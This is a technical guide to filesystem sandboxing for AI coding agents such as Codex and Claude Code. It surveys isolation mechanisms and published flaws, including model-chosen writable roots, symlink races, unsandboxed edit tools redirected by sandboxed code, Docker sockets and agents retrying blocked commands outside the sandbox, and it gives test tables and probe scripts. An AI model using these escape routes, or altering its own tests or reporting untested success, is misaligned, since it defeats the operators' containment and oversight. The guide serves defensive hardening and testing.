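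The host must also enforce any read-only rule. If only the guest mounts a folder as read-only, root in the guest can remount it as writable. Protecting a path inside a writable folder is harder. If the operator shares `~/price-report` as writable and then mounts a separate read-only share of `.git` over it, root in the guest can remove the upper mount and write to the original `.git` underneath. To prevent this, the operator can first make `.git` read-only on the host with a bind mount, then share `~/price-report` as a single tree.

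Virtual disks avoid the file-sharing program. They suit a job with fixed inputs, but an agent working on project files that the programmer is also editing needs a shared folder or regular copying.

### WebAssembly's pre-opened directories

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. A WebAssembly program can reach the operating system only through functions that the runtime provides. WASI is the standard set of these functions for files and other system services. Under WASI, the operator chooses which directories the runtime opens before the program starts.

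For the example job, the runtime would open the directories for `/task/data`, `/task/tests`, `/out` and `/tmp`. The program can then open `prices.csv` inside the data directory, but it can't open a file by its path on the host's disk. The runtime has to reject any request that uses `..` or a symbolic link to leave the directory. By default, the program can't access any other files. Some runtimes can make a pre-opened directory read-only, and with others the operator can place a read-only mount beneath it.

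WASI comes close to pure least privilege, but it requires programs built for WebAssembly. Python can run this way, but libraries with compiled parts, which data analysis and plotting often use, need special versions. WASI also has no standard way to start another program, so an agent can't simply run `make`, Git or a shell. WebAssembly therefore suits a small plug-in or a single calculation better than general coding work.

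### Choosing a mechanism

For the example job, Bubblewrap with Landlock inside it can enforce the whole file policy with little overhead, if the operator accepts the risk of a kernel bug. A server that runs jobs from people who don't trust each other should put each job in its own virtual machine. The operator can still use Bubblewrap inside that machine to stop a job from altering its own copy of the tests, which the virtual machine alone doesn't prevent.

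| Mechanism | File rules it can express | What the operator has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Absent, read-only or writable paths, with nested exceptions | The host's kernel and the launcher's mount order | Needs user namespaces; can't cover files created later |
| Landlock | 17 kinds of access for each directory, without exceptions inside a grant | The host's kernel | Leaves `chmod`, `stat` and other operations uncovered |
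| Seatbelt | Rules by path, with exceptions, including for files created later | The macOS kernel | Works only on Macs, through a deprecated command |
| Windows account with access lists | Allow and deny entries on each file or folder | The Windows kernel and the permissions already on the machine | Needs setup and cleanup |
| Sandlock | Landlock's rules, plus captured changes | The host's kernel and the supervisor | About 5 ms per command; more for requests the supervisor handles |
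| Container | Much the same as Bubblewrap | The host's kernel and the container software | Image upkeep; about 260 ms to start in Wang and Zheng's test |
| gVisor | The same as a container | gVisor and a smaller part of the host's kernel | Slower system calls and some incompatible programs |
| Virtual machine with shared folders | Read-only or writable folders; exceptions need mounts on the host | The hypervisor and the file-sharing program | A second operating system to run and maintain |
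| WebAssembly | Only the directories opened in advance | The runtime | Needs specially built programs, which can't start others |

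## How can a path rule allow more than its author meant?

Sandboxed code may change files that the policy's author meant to protect, even when the kernel enforces every rule it receives. The model may have supplied the path in the rule, or the path may lead somewhere else by the time the launcher uses it. A program outside the sandbox may make the change, or the sandbox may not be running at all. Security advisories and vendors' documentation describe all four problems in current coding agents.

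### A boundary chosen by the model

When a coding agent runs a command, the model often supplies both the command and its starting directory. Relative paths depend on that directory, so `make report` works in `~/price-report` but fails in most other places. Starting in a different directory normally gives a command no extra access, so letting the model choose seems harmless.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 of OpenAI's Codex could treat the model's working directory as the sandbox's writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. A command that the model started in the home directory could therefore have write access to everything in it. The flaw didn't affect the block on network access. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10.

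An attacker could try to exploit this through prompt injection, but an ordinary mistake could also cause harm. A model might run a command from the home directory to compare two projects there, and a badly written deletion could then reach all the user's files. The operating system would enforce the wrong boundary without reporting an error, because the rule it received was valid.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 by basing the boundary on where the user started the session. Codex also converts the path to its canonical form, which is the full path with every symbolic link and `..` resolved. Comparing the text of two paths isn't enough, because `~/price-report/../letters` begins with the project's path but leads to a different folder, and `~/price-report-old` begins with the same characters but is a different project.

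A repository can also influence the sandbox boundary. Claude Code's sandbox makes a temporary directory writable, so whoever chooses its location sets part of the policy. *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that a project's settings file can no longer set `TMPDIR` or `CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR`, which must now come from the shell, the user's settings or an administrator's. Ishikawa gives no reason for the change, but it prevents a downloaded project from choosing the directory. The same release rejects plugin commands that point outside the plugin's own directory.

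### A name that changes after approval

A user who approves write access to a path assumes that it will still lead to the same directory when the sandbox starts. That assumption fails in a check-to-use race, where the path comes to lead to a different directory after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

Zed gives the example of an agent that can already write to `/foo` and asks for access to `/foo/bar`. The request looks harmless, so the user approves it. If another process replaces `/foo/bar` with a symbolic link to `/home/alice` before Zed passes the path to Bubblewrap, the new sandbox mounts Alice's home directory as writable.

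The link by itself gives code in a running sandbox no extra access, because the kernel follows the link, finds that the target is outside the write grants and refuses the write. The weakness is in the launcher, which runs outside the sandbox and looks up the name again when it builds the next sandbox.

According to Zed, the gap between approval and mounting usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but attackers can try repeatedly, and some techniques lengthen it. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and refuses to run the command. Without that protection, a malicious agent could gain write access to any directory it could read.

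The launcher needs to keep track of the directory itself, because checking the path again just before mounting would shorten the gap without closing it. When a program opens a directory, the kernel returns a handle, a number that keeps referring to that directory even if someone renames it or puts a link under its old name. The launcher can open the directory before asking for approval, show the user its real location, and keep the handle until the mount is ready. If `/foo/bar` was already a link when the agent made the request, the user would see `/home/alice` in the prompt.

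Some mounting tools accept only a path. With these, the launcher can make the mount and then compare the mounted directory's filesystem and inode numbers with those of the open handle. If they differ, it should refuse to start the command. The comparison has to come after the mount because the path could change between an earlier check and the mount, while an existing mount stays attached to its directory even if the path changes.

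### Opening files beneath an approved directory

A program that opens many files in an untrusted directory, such as the collector or an agent's editing tool, faces the same problem with each file. Linux 5.6 added the `openat2` system call to address this. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, a program supplies a directory handle, a path to look up from there, and flags that restrict how the kernel resolves each component of the path. The kernel applies these restrictions while it opens the file, so the program doesn't need a separate check beforehand.

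| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses a path that leaves the directory, and any absolute symbolic link |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the directory as `/`, so absolute links lead to places inside it |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses symbolic links anywhere in the path |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Refuses special links in `/proc`, some of which can lead out of a container |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuses to cross into another mount, including a bind mount |

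An editing tool can use `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which allows the relative links that many projects contain between their own folders. It should also set `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS`, because `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks magic links but may not in future versions.

The collector can be stricter and refuse all symbolic links, because the example job has no reason to put any in `/out`. `O_NOFOLLOW` is enough while the results are directly in `/out`, but it checks only the last component of a path. If the job saved its figure as `/out/charts/figure.png`, `O_NOFOLLOW` would reject a link named `figure.png` but not one named `charts`.

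The kernel returns one error when it detects an escape and another when it can't rule out an escape because something may have changed during a `..` step. The program may retry `openat2` after the second error. It must not switch to an ordinary `open` after either error, or on an older kernel without `openat2`, because that would restore the original flaw.

These checks are hard to write correctly, which is a good reason to use the kernel's version where one exists. FreeBSD's earlier flag for this purpose had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one based on Linux's design. On systems without a kernel version, a program can open one path component at a time, starting each lookup from the handle of the previous directory and refusing every link and `..`.

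`openat2` also protects only the program that calls it. If an editing tool opens a script safely and then gives its path to a code formatter, the formatter looks up the path again and may reach a different file. The flags don't block hard links, so the collector still has to reject files with more than one name.

### Programs that write on the agent's behalf

Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools run outside the sandbox around the agent's commands, though people can easily assume that the sandbox covers everything the agent does. Sandboxed code that cannot write to a file may be able to cause one of these tools to write to it instead.

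GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a case in which a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link from the workspace to a location outside it. When Claude Code's own process later wrote to a path that passed through the link, it changed the outside location without asking the user. Neither the command nor the application could have done this alone. MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) classifies the flaw under both path traversal and link following.

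A tool that resolves links before checking permission can detect a link that is already there, but sandboxed code may still change the link between the check and the write. Claude Code 2.1.251, released four months after that advisory, fixed a flaw of this kind. Ishikawa reports that Read, Write and Edit could follow links swapped after the permission check and so reach files outside the approved locations.

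This appears to be CVE-2026-88968. Ishikawa gives no CVE number, but *Claude Code below 2.1.251...* (rulestack, 2026) uses that number for a flaw with the same effect in earlier versions on macOS. The sandbox around shell commands could not have stopped the redirected edit because the Edit tool ran outside it.

Version 2.1.251 also fixed two search tools, Grep and Glob, which had not applied rules against reading certain files when the search path was a link. It fixed another tool that had read a script before checking whether the session was allowed to, and then quoted the script in error messages. Anthropic also changed how Claude Code creates the files that hold a sandboxed command's output, so the command can no longer redirect or replace them. Anthropic is finding and fixing these problems, but every tool outside the sandbox needs its own correct check.

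Sandbox rules and the permission rules for file tools also use different path formats. Anthropic treats `/task/expected` as a path from the computer's root directory in a sandbox rule, but as a path inside the project in a permission rule, where a path from the root must start with two slashes. To keep both shell commands and file tools away from the expected answers, a user has to write `/task/expected` in the sandbox rule and `//task/expected` in the permission rule. Copying the first form into a permission rule would protect the wrong folder.

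On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added the setting `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, it makes Write, Edit and a notebook-editing tool refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. This removes the risk that a user approves such a write by mistake. But the check still happens inside Claude Code, so it depends on the tools handling links correctly.

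Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine gives better protection, because a misdirected edit can then change only the files available inside it. This does much less to limit a connector that changes files in an online account, so the connector needs its own restricted permissions.

### Access to Docker and other services

A service running outside the sandbox can create a similar problem. For example, access to Docker's socket can let a sandboxed program change files that its own policy protects. The sandbox didn't start Docker's background service, so the sandbox's file rules don't apply to it.

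Codex lets users allow access to particular sockets, a feature OpenAI calls "a local escape hatch for tools such as Docker" and advises using sparingly. Claude Code on Linux needs an optional seccomp filter to block sockets. The sandbox can run without it, so a user who hasn't installed it may have working file rules but no protection against requests to local services.

On WSL 2, the same filter can stop sandboxed commands from starting Windows programs, because WSL sends those requests to Windows through a socket. A user who sets `allowAllUnixSockets` to run one Windows program opens every other socket too, so sandboxed commands can also control Docker if the user's account has access to its socket.

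Claude Code users can instead let specific commands run outside the sandbox by listing them in `excludedCommands`. An entry for `docker compose *` doesn't apply to a script that runs Docker, or to a longer command line that also contains `npm ci`, unless another entry covers `npm ci`. A command written in an unexpected way can get past a ban, but one that doesn't match `excludedCommands` usually stays in the sandbox, so a missed match is more likely to cause an error than to grant extra access.

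Anthropic warns that a command that matches a rule may still act on files Claude can edit, as `docker compose` does when it reads its instructions from a file in the project. An operator could make that file read-only to both the shell and the editing tools, but the agent might also control scripts or build files that the containers use.

The simplest solution is to give the agent no access to Docker, which works for the example job. An agent that must build and test containers can use a separate Docker service inside a virtual machine. Those containers can mount only files that exist in the virtual machine, so the operator should not share a home directory with that machine.

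### Rules that are not in force

A correct policy has no effect if the sandbox isn't running. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs Bubblewrap and socat, a network relay. If either is missing, or if the platform doesn't support the sandbox, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A programmer could copy a settings file to a new laptop and have none of its file rules enforced.

Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox can't start. It doesn't prevent Claude from retrying a failed command outside a working sandbox, which needs the separate `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, such a retry runs without asking anyone. An unattended session therefore needs both settings:

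```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The operator also has to check `excludedCommands`, because matching commands still run outside the sandbox. The version matters too, because before 2.1.285 a project's settings could re-enable retries that the user had turned off in their own settings.

Anthropic's default is defensible when someone is watching, because Claude Code can still prompt the user for approval before it runs an unsandboxed command. The default also lets a team that uses several operating systems share one settings file. But nobody reads the prompts in an unattended job, and a job that runs without its sandbox may still produce a normal-looking report.

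Codex refuses in more of these situations. On a Mac, if the system can't enforce the selected policy, Codex does not run the command. On Linux and Windows, it rejects combinations of nested rules that the available sandbox can't support. If a profile's filesystem section is missing or empty, Codex keeps access restricted and shows a warning.

Codex users can still end up with a different policy from the one they wrote. Permission profiles don't combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses the older settings instead of the default profile, unless an administrator has set a list of allowed profiles. An old line in the user's configuration could therefore replace the `price-report` profile and make the whole project folder writable. Without an administrator's list, users have to remove the older settings for the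 profile to take effect.

Claude Code's `filesystem.disabled` setting turns off the sandbox's file isolation but keeps its network restrictions. By default, commands still run without prompts because they count as sandboxed, even though they can change any file the user can. This may suit someone who only wants to control network connections, but a user who sees that the sandbox is on could easily assume it protects files.

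An operator can make the same mistake in a launch script. If the script runs the example job directly whenever Bubblewrap fails, one missing package gives the job the user's full access. The script should stop and report the error instead.

### When path rules are enough

To fix the first two problems within the file policy, the launcher has to take the boundary from the user or operator and tie each grant to an open directory instead of looking up the directory by name again later. More detailed path rules would not have helped with the Codex flaw, because Codex could replace the intended boundary with a directory the model chose.

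Programs outside the sandbox usually need a wider boundary. An operator can hide a service's socket with a path rule, but the command sandbox can't restrict an editing tool or hook that runs outside it. If the sandbox isn't running, its path rules have no effect, so the launcher has to refuse to start the job.

For the agent working in `~/price-report`, this means running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine where the project is the only writable host folder. The operator, not the repository, should choose the shared folders. A project's development-container settings can specify extra mounts, so using them without review would again let untrusted files determine the boundary.

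The example job needs less because its operator chooses every path before the job starts, nobody approves new ones during the run, and it has no outside editing tools or access to Docker. Bubblewrap with a fixed set of mounts is enough to enforce its path rules, provided the job cannot start without Bubblewrap.

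## How is a file policy tested?

A mistake in a file policy often produces no error. A launcher that makes its mounts in the wrong order still starts the job, and months may pass before anything writes to the exposed path. To find such mistakes, the operator can run a small test program in the sandbox. The program attempts both the changes the policy forbids and the changes the job needs, and the operator compares the results with a list of expected ones.

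### A test table for the example job

This table gives the expected results when the example job runs in Bubblewrap with the Landlock rules applied inside. "Yes" means the attempt should succeed. `/usr/local/bin` represents the paths that the job can read but has no grant to write.

| Path | Create a file | Modify a file | Rename a file | Delete a file | Create a symbolic link | Change permissions |
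|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/task/data` | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| `/task/tests` | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| `/out` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `/tmp` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `/usr/local/bin` | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Of the 30 attempts, 10 should succeed and 20 should fail. Changing permissions works in `/out` and `/tmp` because Landlock doesn't control such changes. This is harmless there because the collector copies the results into new files of its own.

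The test program should test hard links separately. The job can give a file in `/out` a second name, which the collector will reject, but it must not be able to link an input file into `/out`. The test program should also try to rename `/task` itself and to list the user's home directory, and both attempts should fail.

A test of a read-only mount can pass even if the operator forgot to make the mount read-only. For example, if the test file in `/task/data` belongs to root and the job runs as an ordinary user, file permissions can block the change. The test files should therefore belong to the job's user and have write permission, so that only the sandbox can prevent the change.

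The error message helps identify which rule blocked the access. A read-only mount gives "Read-only file system", and Landlock gives "Permission denied". "No such file or directory" often means the test program used the wrong path.

Some commands don't perform the operation they appear to. `sed -i` writes a new file and renames it over the original, so it doesn't test whether a file can be modified in place, but appending a line with `>>` does. `mv` renames a file within one filesystem, but between two filesystems it copies the file and deletes the original.

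The operator should run these tests on a copy of the inputs, because a deletion test that finds a defect deletes the file. They should also run the tests in the table twice, once with the mounts alone and once with Landlock added. Otherwise Landlock could block a write to a mount that the operator forgot to make read-only, and nobody would notice the mistake until a job started without Landlock. In the test run without Landlock, creating symbolic links in `/out` and `/tmp` should succeed.

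### Forbidden successes and needed failures

A policy that allows an operation it should forbid is obviously defective, because the job could change its tests or data. Blocking an operation the job needs is also a defect. If the job can't write to `/out`, for example, it produces no results, and whoever has to fix it in a hurry may grant too much access or turn off the sandbox.

Codex had a defect of the second kind in March 2026. Its Linux sandbox would not start if the list of writable directories included one that didn't exist, which could happen when someone used the same settings on Windows and in WSL. OpenAI had added the existence check to give users a clearer error message, but decided it was too strict. Codex now ignores the missing directory, and OpenAI added tests for this case. Ignoring a missing write grant is safe because it gives the job no extra access, but ignoring a missing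 protected path can leave a gap in protection.

Testing that needed access works also makes the other results more trustworthy. A sandbox that can't run any program would pass all 20 of the table's "No" tests, and only the "Yes" tests would reveal the problem. In their ten checks of Sandlock, Wang and Zheng similarly pair a read outside the granted paths with one inside them, and do the same for writes and network connections. They also check that one stage of a job can read a private directory while another stage cannot.

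Anthropic likewise recommends checking that Claude Code's sandbox settings don't block legitimate work. After working through the table, the operator of the example job can check this by running the complete job and confirming that the collector accepts its results.

### How OpenAI tests protected folders

OpenAI's *feat* #1765 (the title is short for "feature") is a change to Codex's source code that made `.git` read-only inside a writable repository on Macs. It came with a test that tries to create three files under each of four policies:

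| Policy | File beside the repository | File in the repository | File in `.git` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder containing the repository is writable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The repository is writable | No | Yes | No |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only | No | No | No |

After each attempt, the test checks whether the command reported success and whether the file exists. The second check matters because a command can report an error after making a change, or report success without making one.

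The first row shows that a test can pass even when `.git` is exposed. At the time, Codex protected only a `.git` folder directly inside the writable directory. If a user made a repository's parent folder writable, Codex left the repository's `.git` writable too. OpenAI's developers chose this because the user had already accepted the risk of working outside a repository, and their test checks for this behavior. Someone who saw only that all the tests passed could easily assume that `.git` was always protected.

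The test also skips itself when it runs inside Codex's Mac sandbox, because one Seatbelt sandbox can't start another. It prints a message and returns early, which Rust's test runner counts as a pass. An agent that runs the tests inside the sandbox can report success without testing the protection. OpenAI instructs agents working on Codex not to add or change code related to this skip. A project with similar tests should also run them outside the sandbox before each release and treat a skipped security test as a failure.

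Other tests in the same change compared the policy text that Codex generated with the text its developers expected. This can catch a missing rule, but it doesn't show whether macOS enforces the rules. A later change, OpenAI's *feat* #8088, also protected `.codex` and made one of these tests run real commands under the generated policy.

The first command tries to replace the setting `read-only` in `.codex/config.toml` with `danger-full-access`, and the second tries to create a Git hook containing the word "pwned!". The test checks that both fail with the exact error "Operation not permitted", that the settings file is unchanged, and that the hook doesn't exist. It also checks that a third command can write an ordinary file in the same project. These tests cover creating and modifying files but not renaming, deleting or linking them, so the example job's table is broader.

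Operators can test their own Codex profiles without involving a model. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program in the Codex sandbox:

```bash
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile price-report \
  touch /task/data/probe
```

This should fail, and the same command with `/out/probe` should succeed. The operator can run the whole table this way after changing the profile or upgrading Codex.

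### Claude Code's sandbox probe

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a short manual test. The user asks Claude to run several commands, including one that uses `touch` to create `~/sandbox-probe`. If the file appears even though the sandbox isn't set to allow writes to the home directory, the sandbox isn't working. The user should then delete the file and open the `/sandbox` panel to check that the sandbox is on and its software is installed.

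Anthropic warns users not to type the test command themselves at Claude Code's `!` prompt. Commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox, so the file can appear even if the sandbox is working. Before version 2.1.260, strict sandbox mode covered commands typed at this prompt in every session, so a test that was valid in strict mode then may not be valid now.

If the sandbox blocks the command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox and create the file anyway. Anthropic tells users to decline the retry, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false before the test prevents it. The user should also check for the file from an ordinary terminal, since its absence is stronger evidence than a model's report that the command failed.

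The probe tests one forbidden write by one shell command. It doesn't test the Edit tool or protected paths inside the project. The panel's Config tab lists most of the protected paths under "Denied within allowed", so the user can ask Claude to try creating a harmless file at each one. The Edit tool runs outside the sandbox, so it needs separate tests.

### Searching for every writable place

The test table checks only paths that somebody thought of. To find others, the operator can run a search inside the sandbox that tries to create a file in every directory:

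```bash
find / /dev /out /task /tmp /usr \
  -path /proc -prune -o -type d -print0 2>/dev/null |
while IFS= read -r -d '' dir; do
  probe="$dir/.write-probe"
  if ( : > "$probe" ) 2>/dev/null; then
    printf '%s\n' "$dir"
    rm -f -- "$probe"
  fi
done | sort -u
```

The script tries to create a file in each directory, prints the directory if it succeeds, and then deletes the file. It skips `/proc`, which holds information about running processes rather than stored files. For the example job, it should print only `/out`, `/tmp` and any directories inside them.

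The operator then compares this output with the justification record, which gives a reason for every write grant. A path that appears only in the record is a grant that doesn't work, while one that appears only in the output is an accidental grant. For instance, if the operator forgot to make Bubblewrap's own `/dev` and root directory read-only, a search with the mounts alone would print `/dev` and `/`.

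A search can also fail unnoticed. The example's Landlock rules don't let the job list `/`, so a search that started only there would miss everything below it. The script therefore names the main directories separately. The operator can confirm the search worked by checking that it printed `/out` and `/tmp`.

Some writable files are in directories where the job can't create new files. A second pass can find these by opening every existing file for appending without writing anything. `find -writable` is quicker, but it ignores Landlock's rules, so it can list paths where a real write would fail.

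Codex performs a narrower search on Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that a write must pass two checks there. The user's account needs permission, and so does at least one identity on a special list attached to the process. Codex adds an identity of its own to that list, which also includes Everyone, the Windows group that covers all users. A write to a folder that Everyone can write to therefore passes both checks, even if the policy doesn't mention the folder.

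OpenAI describes the same weakness in its experimental Windows sandbox. Codex searches for folders that the Windows Everyone group can write to and recommends that the user remove that access. According to OpenAI's *more world-writable warning improvements*, the warning also records whether the search failed, meaning Codex could not verify the protection. Otherwise, a failed search could look the same as one that found nothing.

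When a user works in a Git worktree, an extra working folder that shares its history with another repository, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to a location outside the project. They can write to the main repository's `.git` directory, except its hooks and configuration, because Git stores commits there. This access is deliberate, but a user who has read only that commands can write to the working directory would not expect it.

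### Edge cases

Ordinary test files don't reveal problems that depend on how the sandbox starts or what already exists on the machine. The operator can create those conditions on purpose:

| Condition | How to create it | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing protected file | Remove `.codex` from a copy of `~/price-report` | Create `.codex/config.toml` | Refused |
| Symbolic link | From the host, put a link to `/task/data/prices.csv` in the scratch space | Append a line through the link | Refused |
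| Nested mount | Attach a small writable disk at `/srv/prices/old` | Create a file in `/task/data/old` | Refused |
| Child process | Start a background process, then end its parent | Create a file in `/task/tests` | Refused |
| Full byte cap | Empty `/out` | Write 20,000,000 bytes, then 1,000 more | The first write succeeds; the second fails partway |
| Full file-count cap | Empty `/out` | Create 17 empty files | 16 succeed; the last fails |
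| Missing software | Remove Bubblewrap from a test machine | Start the job | The launcher stops with an error and the job never runs |

The expected result for a missing file depends on the product. For Codex on Linux, Bolin's tests check that the sandbox protects any missing path the user has chosen to protect. However, an operator who tests a missing `.git` there should expect to be able to create it and record this as a known gap. The test should also check that the sandbox leaves no placeholder behind.

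The paths in a policy can also contain symbolic links. In April 2026, OpenAI added Linux tests for a writable folder reached through a link and for a protected folder that is itself a link. Users had reported failures in both cases.

On Windows and most Macs, the tests should also change the capitalisation of protected names, because the filesystem normally treats `.GiT` and `.git` as the same folder. In an early version of Codex's Windows sandbox, the policy treated them as different, so a write to `.GiT` got through. OpenAI's *Windows Sandbox Status* listed this as a known failure when 37 of 42 tests passed. In another failed test, the sandbox exited before the program under test printed anything, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether the protection worked. These results help an operator more than a general statement that the sandbox is experimental, because they show which protections need another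 safeguard.

The test should check that child processes have the same limits as the program that started them, even after that program ends. It should also check that no process survives the job.

The cap tests try both sides of each limit because a cap that is too low can prevent the job from saving its results. The extra 1,000 bytes exceed the byte cap even after the kernel rounds it up to whole pages. The two tests start with an empty `/out` because running out of either bytes or files produces the same "no space left" error. Another test should keep a large file open, delete it and try to fill `/out` again. That attempt should fail until the program closes the deleted file.

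When testing how the launcher handles missing software, the operator should check that the job's first command didn't run, not just that the launcher reported an error. The operator should repeat the test with Bubblewrap installed but user namespaces turned off, because Bubblewrap then can't create the sandbox.

Codex had a gap of this kind in January 2026. If the system refused to create a user namespace, a change described by OpenAI made Codex skip its read-only mounts and report success, so that it could still apply Landlock. OpenAI had added those mounts because Landlock alone can't protect `.git` inside a writable repository. Testers could have found the problem by trying to write to `.git` on such a machine, but not by checking only whether the sandbox started.

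Sandlock is stricter about missing features. It checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports and refuses to run on anything older than Linux 6.12. It also has a command that reports which features are available, so an operator can check a new machine before sending jobs to it.

### Why repetition is a poor test for races

The tests so far should give the same result every time, but the success of a check-to-use race depends on timing. If an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

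If a race succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a test has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once in 10,000 tries and an 86% chance in 20,000. Reaching 95% takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) tries, or about 30,000. With a launcher that starts in 6 milliseconds, that takes three minutes. With a container that starts in 260 milliseconds, it takes more than two hours. For a race that succeeds once in a million tries, reaching 95% would take 5 hours with the faster launcher and 9 days with the container.

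If 30,000 attempts all fail, that is good evidence that the race succeeds less than about once in 10,000 tries under the conditions of the test, but it doesn't show that the race is gone. The gap between the check and the use may be longer on a busy machine or with a slow disk, and an attacker can keep trying after the operator stops testing.

It is better to remove the race by keeping the approved directory open, so that renaming it can't redirect the write grant. To test the repair without relying on lucky timing, the operator can use a test version of the launcher that pauses just after the user approves the directory. During the pause, the test replaces the directory with a link to another one. When the launcher continues, it should either refuse to start the sandbox or give access only to the original directory. This run tests a swap only at that moment, but the developers can add a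 pause at every other point where the launcher uses a path.

### Checks before deployment

A policy can pass every test on one machine and then lose a setting when somebody copies it to another. On Kubernetes, the operator can have the cluster reject any new pod whose containers don't have a read-only root. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a built-in type of rule that checks requests before Kubernetes accepts them, can contain this test:

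```yaml
validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.all(c,
        has(c.securityContext) &&
        has(c.securityContext.readOnlyRootFilesystem) &&
        c.securityContext.readOnlyRootFilesystem)
    message: "Every container needs a read-only root"
```

The operator has to write or install such a rule because Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards, its ready-made sets of security requirements, don't require a read-only root even at their strictest level. Kubernetes stores the rule but doesn't apply it unless there is also a binding, a separate object that puts the rule into force.

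This expression checks only a pod's main containers. Init containers, which run before them, and debugging containers, which someone can add to a running pod, need similar checks. The rule doesn't affect pods that are already running, so the operator has to check or restart those.

The operator should submit two sample pods to the cluster, one with the setting and one without it, and confirm that Kubernetes accepts the first and rejects the second. The command `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` performs this check without starting either pod.

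An admission rule checks a pod's settings without attempting any writes. A pod could pass with a writable host folder mounted at `/task/data`, because the read-only root setting doesn't cover mounted volumes. Additional rules can require input mounts to be read-only and forbid mounting host folders. The tests in the table should still run in a real pod on the cluster, because only an attempted write shows what the combined settings allow.

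### Checks during use

Hashes can show whether a job's inputs changed during a run. Before the job starts, a trusted program outside the sandbox records a hash for each file:

```bash
cd /srv/prices
find . -type f -print0 | sort -z |
  xargs -0 sha256sum > /srv/job/before.sha256
```

After the job ends, the program makes a second list of file hashes and compares it with the first. It should compare the complete lists rather than rely on `sha256sum --check`, which finds changed and missing files but not new ones. Hashing 2 GB usually takes a few seconds, so the operator can do it for every run. The lists have to stay outside the sandbox, where the job can't edit them.

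If a file's hash differs after the job, the job didn't necessarily change it, because another program on the host may have done so. Matching hashes don't prove that the job used the right data. If the inputs were writable, the job could change a price, calculate its result and restore the original before the second check. Hashes can therefore help check the read-only mount but can't replace it.

Logs of refused writes are another source of evidence. The example job normally has one refusal, when pytest tries to create its cache in `/task/tests`. A new refusal after an upgrade may mean that a library has started writing somewhere else. Repeated attempts to change `/task/data` are worth investigating, since no part of the job should need to change it.

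Linux doesn't record all of these refusals automatically. When a read-only mount blocks a write, the program gets an error, but the kernel logs nothing unless the operator has set up an audit rule for failed calls. Recent versions of Landlock can log refusals, but the launcher has to turn this on for the programs it starts. On Macs, *debug sandbox* warns that the system log Codex reads may drop messages. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that a job attempted nothing forbidden.

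The operator can check that the log works by attempting a forbidden write at the start of each run. If the refusal doesn't appear in the log, the operator can't rely on the log for the rest of the run.

### What passing tests cannot show

The tests can miss operations that the tester doesn't know about. One of the failures on OpenAI's Windows list involved alternate data streams, which attach extra contents to a file under a second name. A tester who had never heard of the feature would not have tried it, and the search for writable directories would not have revealed it. The operator should therefore add a test whenever a vendor publishes a new type of escape, even if the vendor's fix is already installed.

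Tests that use ordinary file operations also don't check for kernel bugs that could let hostile code escape. A sandbox that passes them still needs security updates, and it needs a virtual machine if it runs code from strangers.

A policy can pass every test and still let a job write harmful content to files it is supposed to write, such as invented numbers in `/out/results.csv` or malicious code in `src/load.py`. The file tests correctly show these writes as allowed, so someone has to check the results and the code to find the harm.
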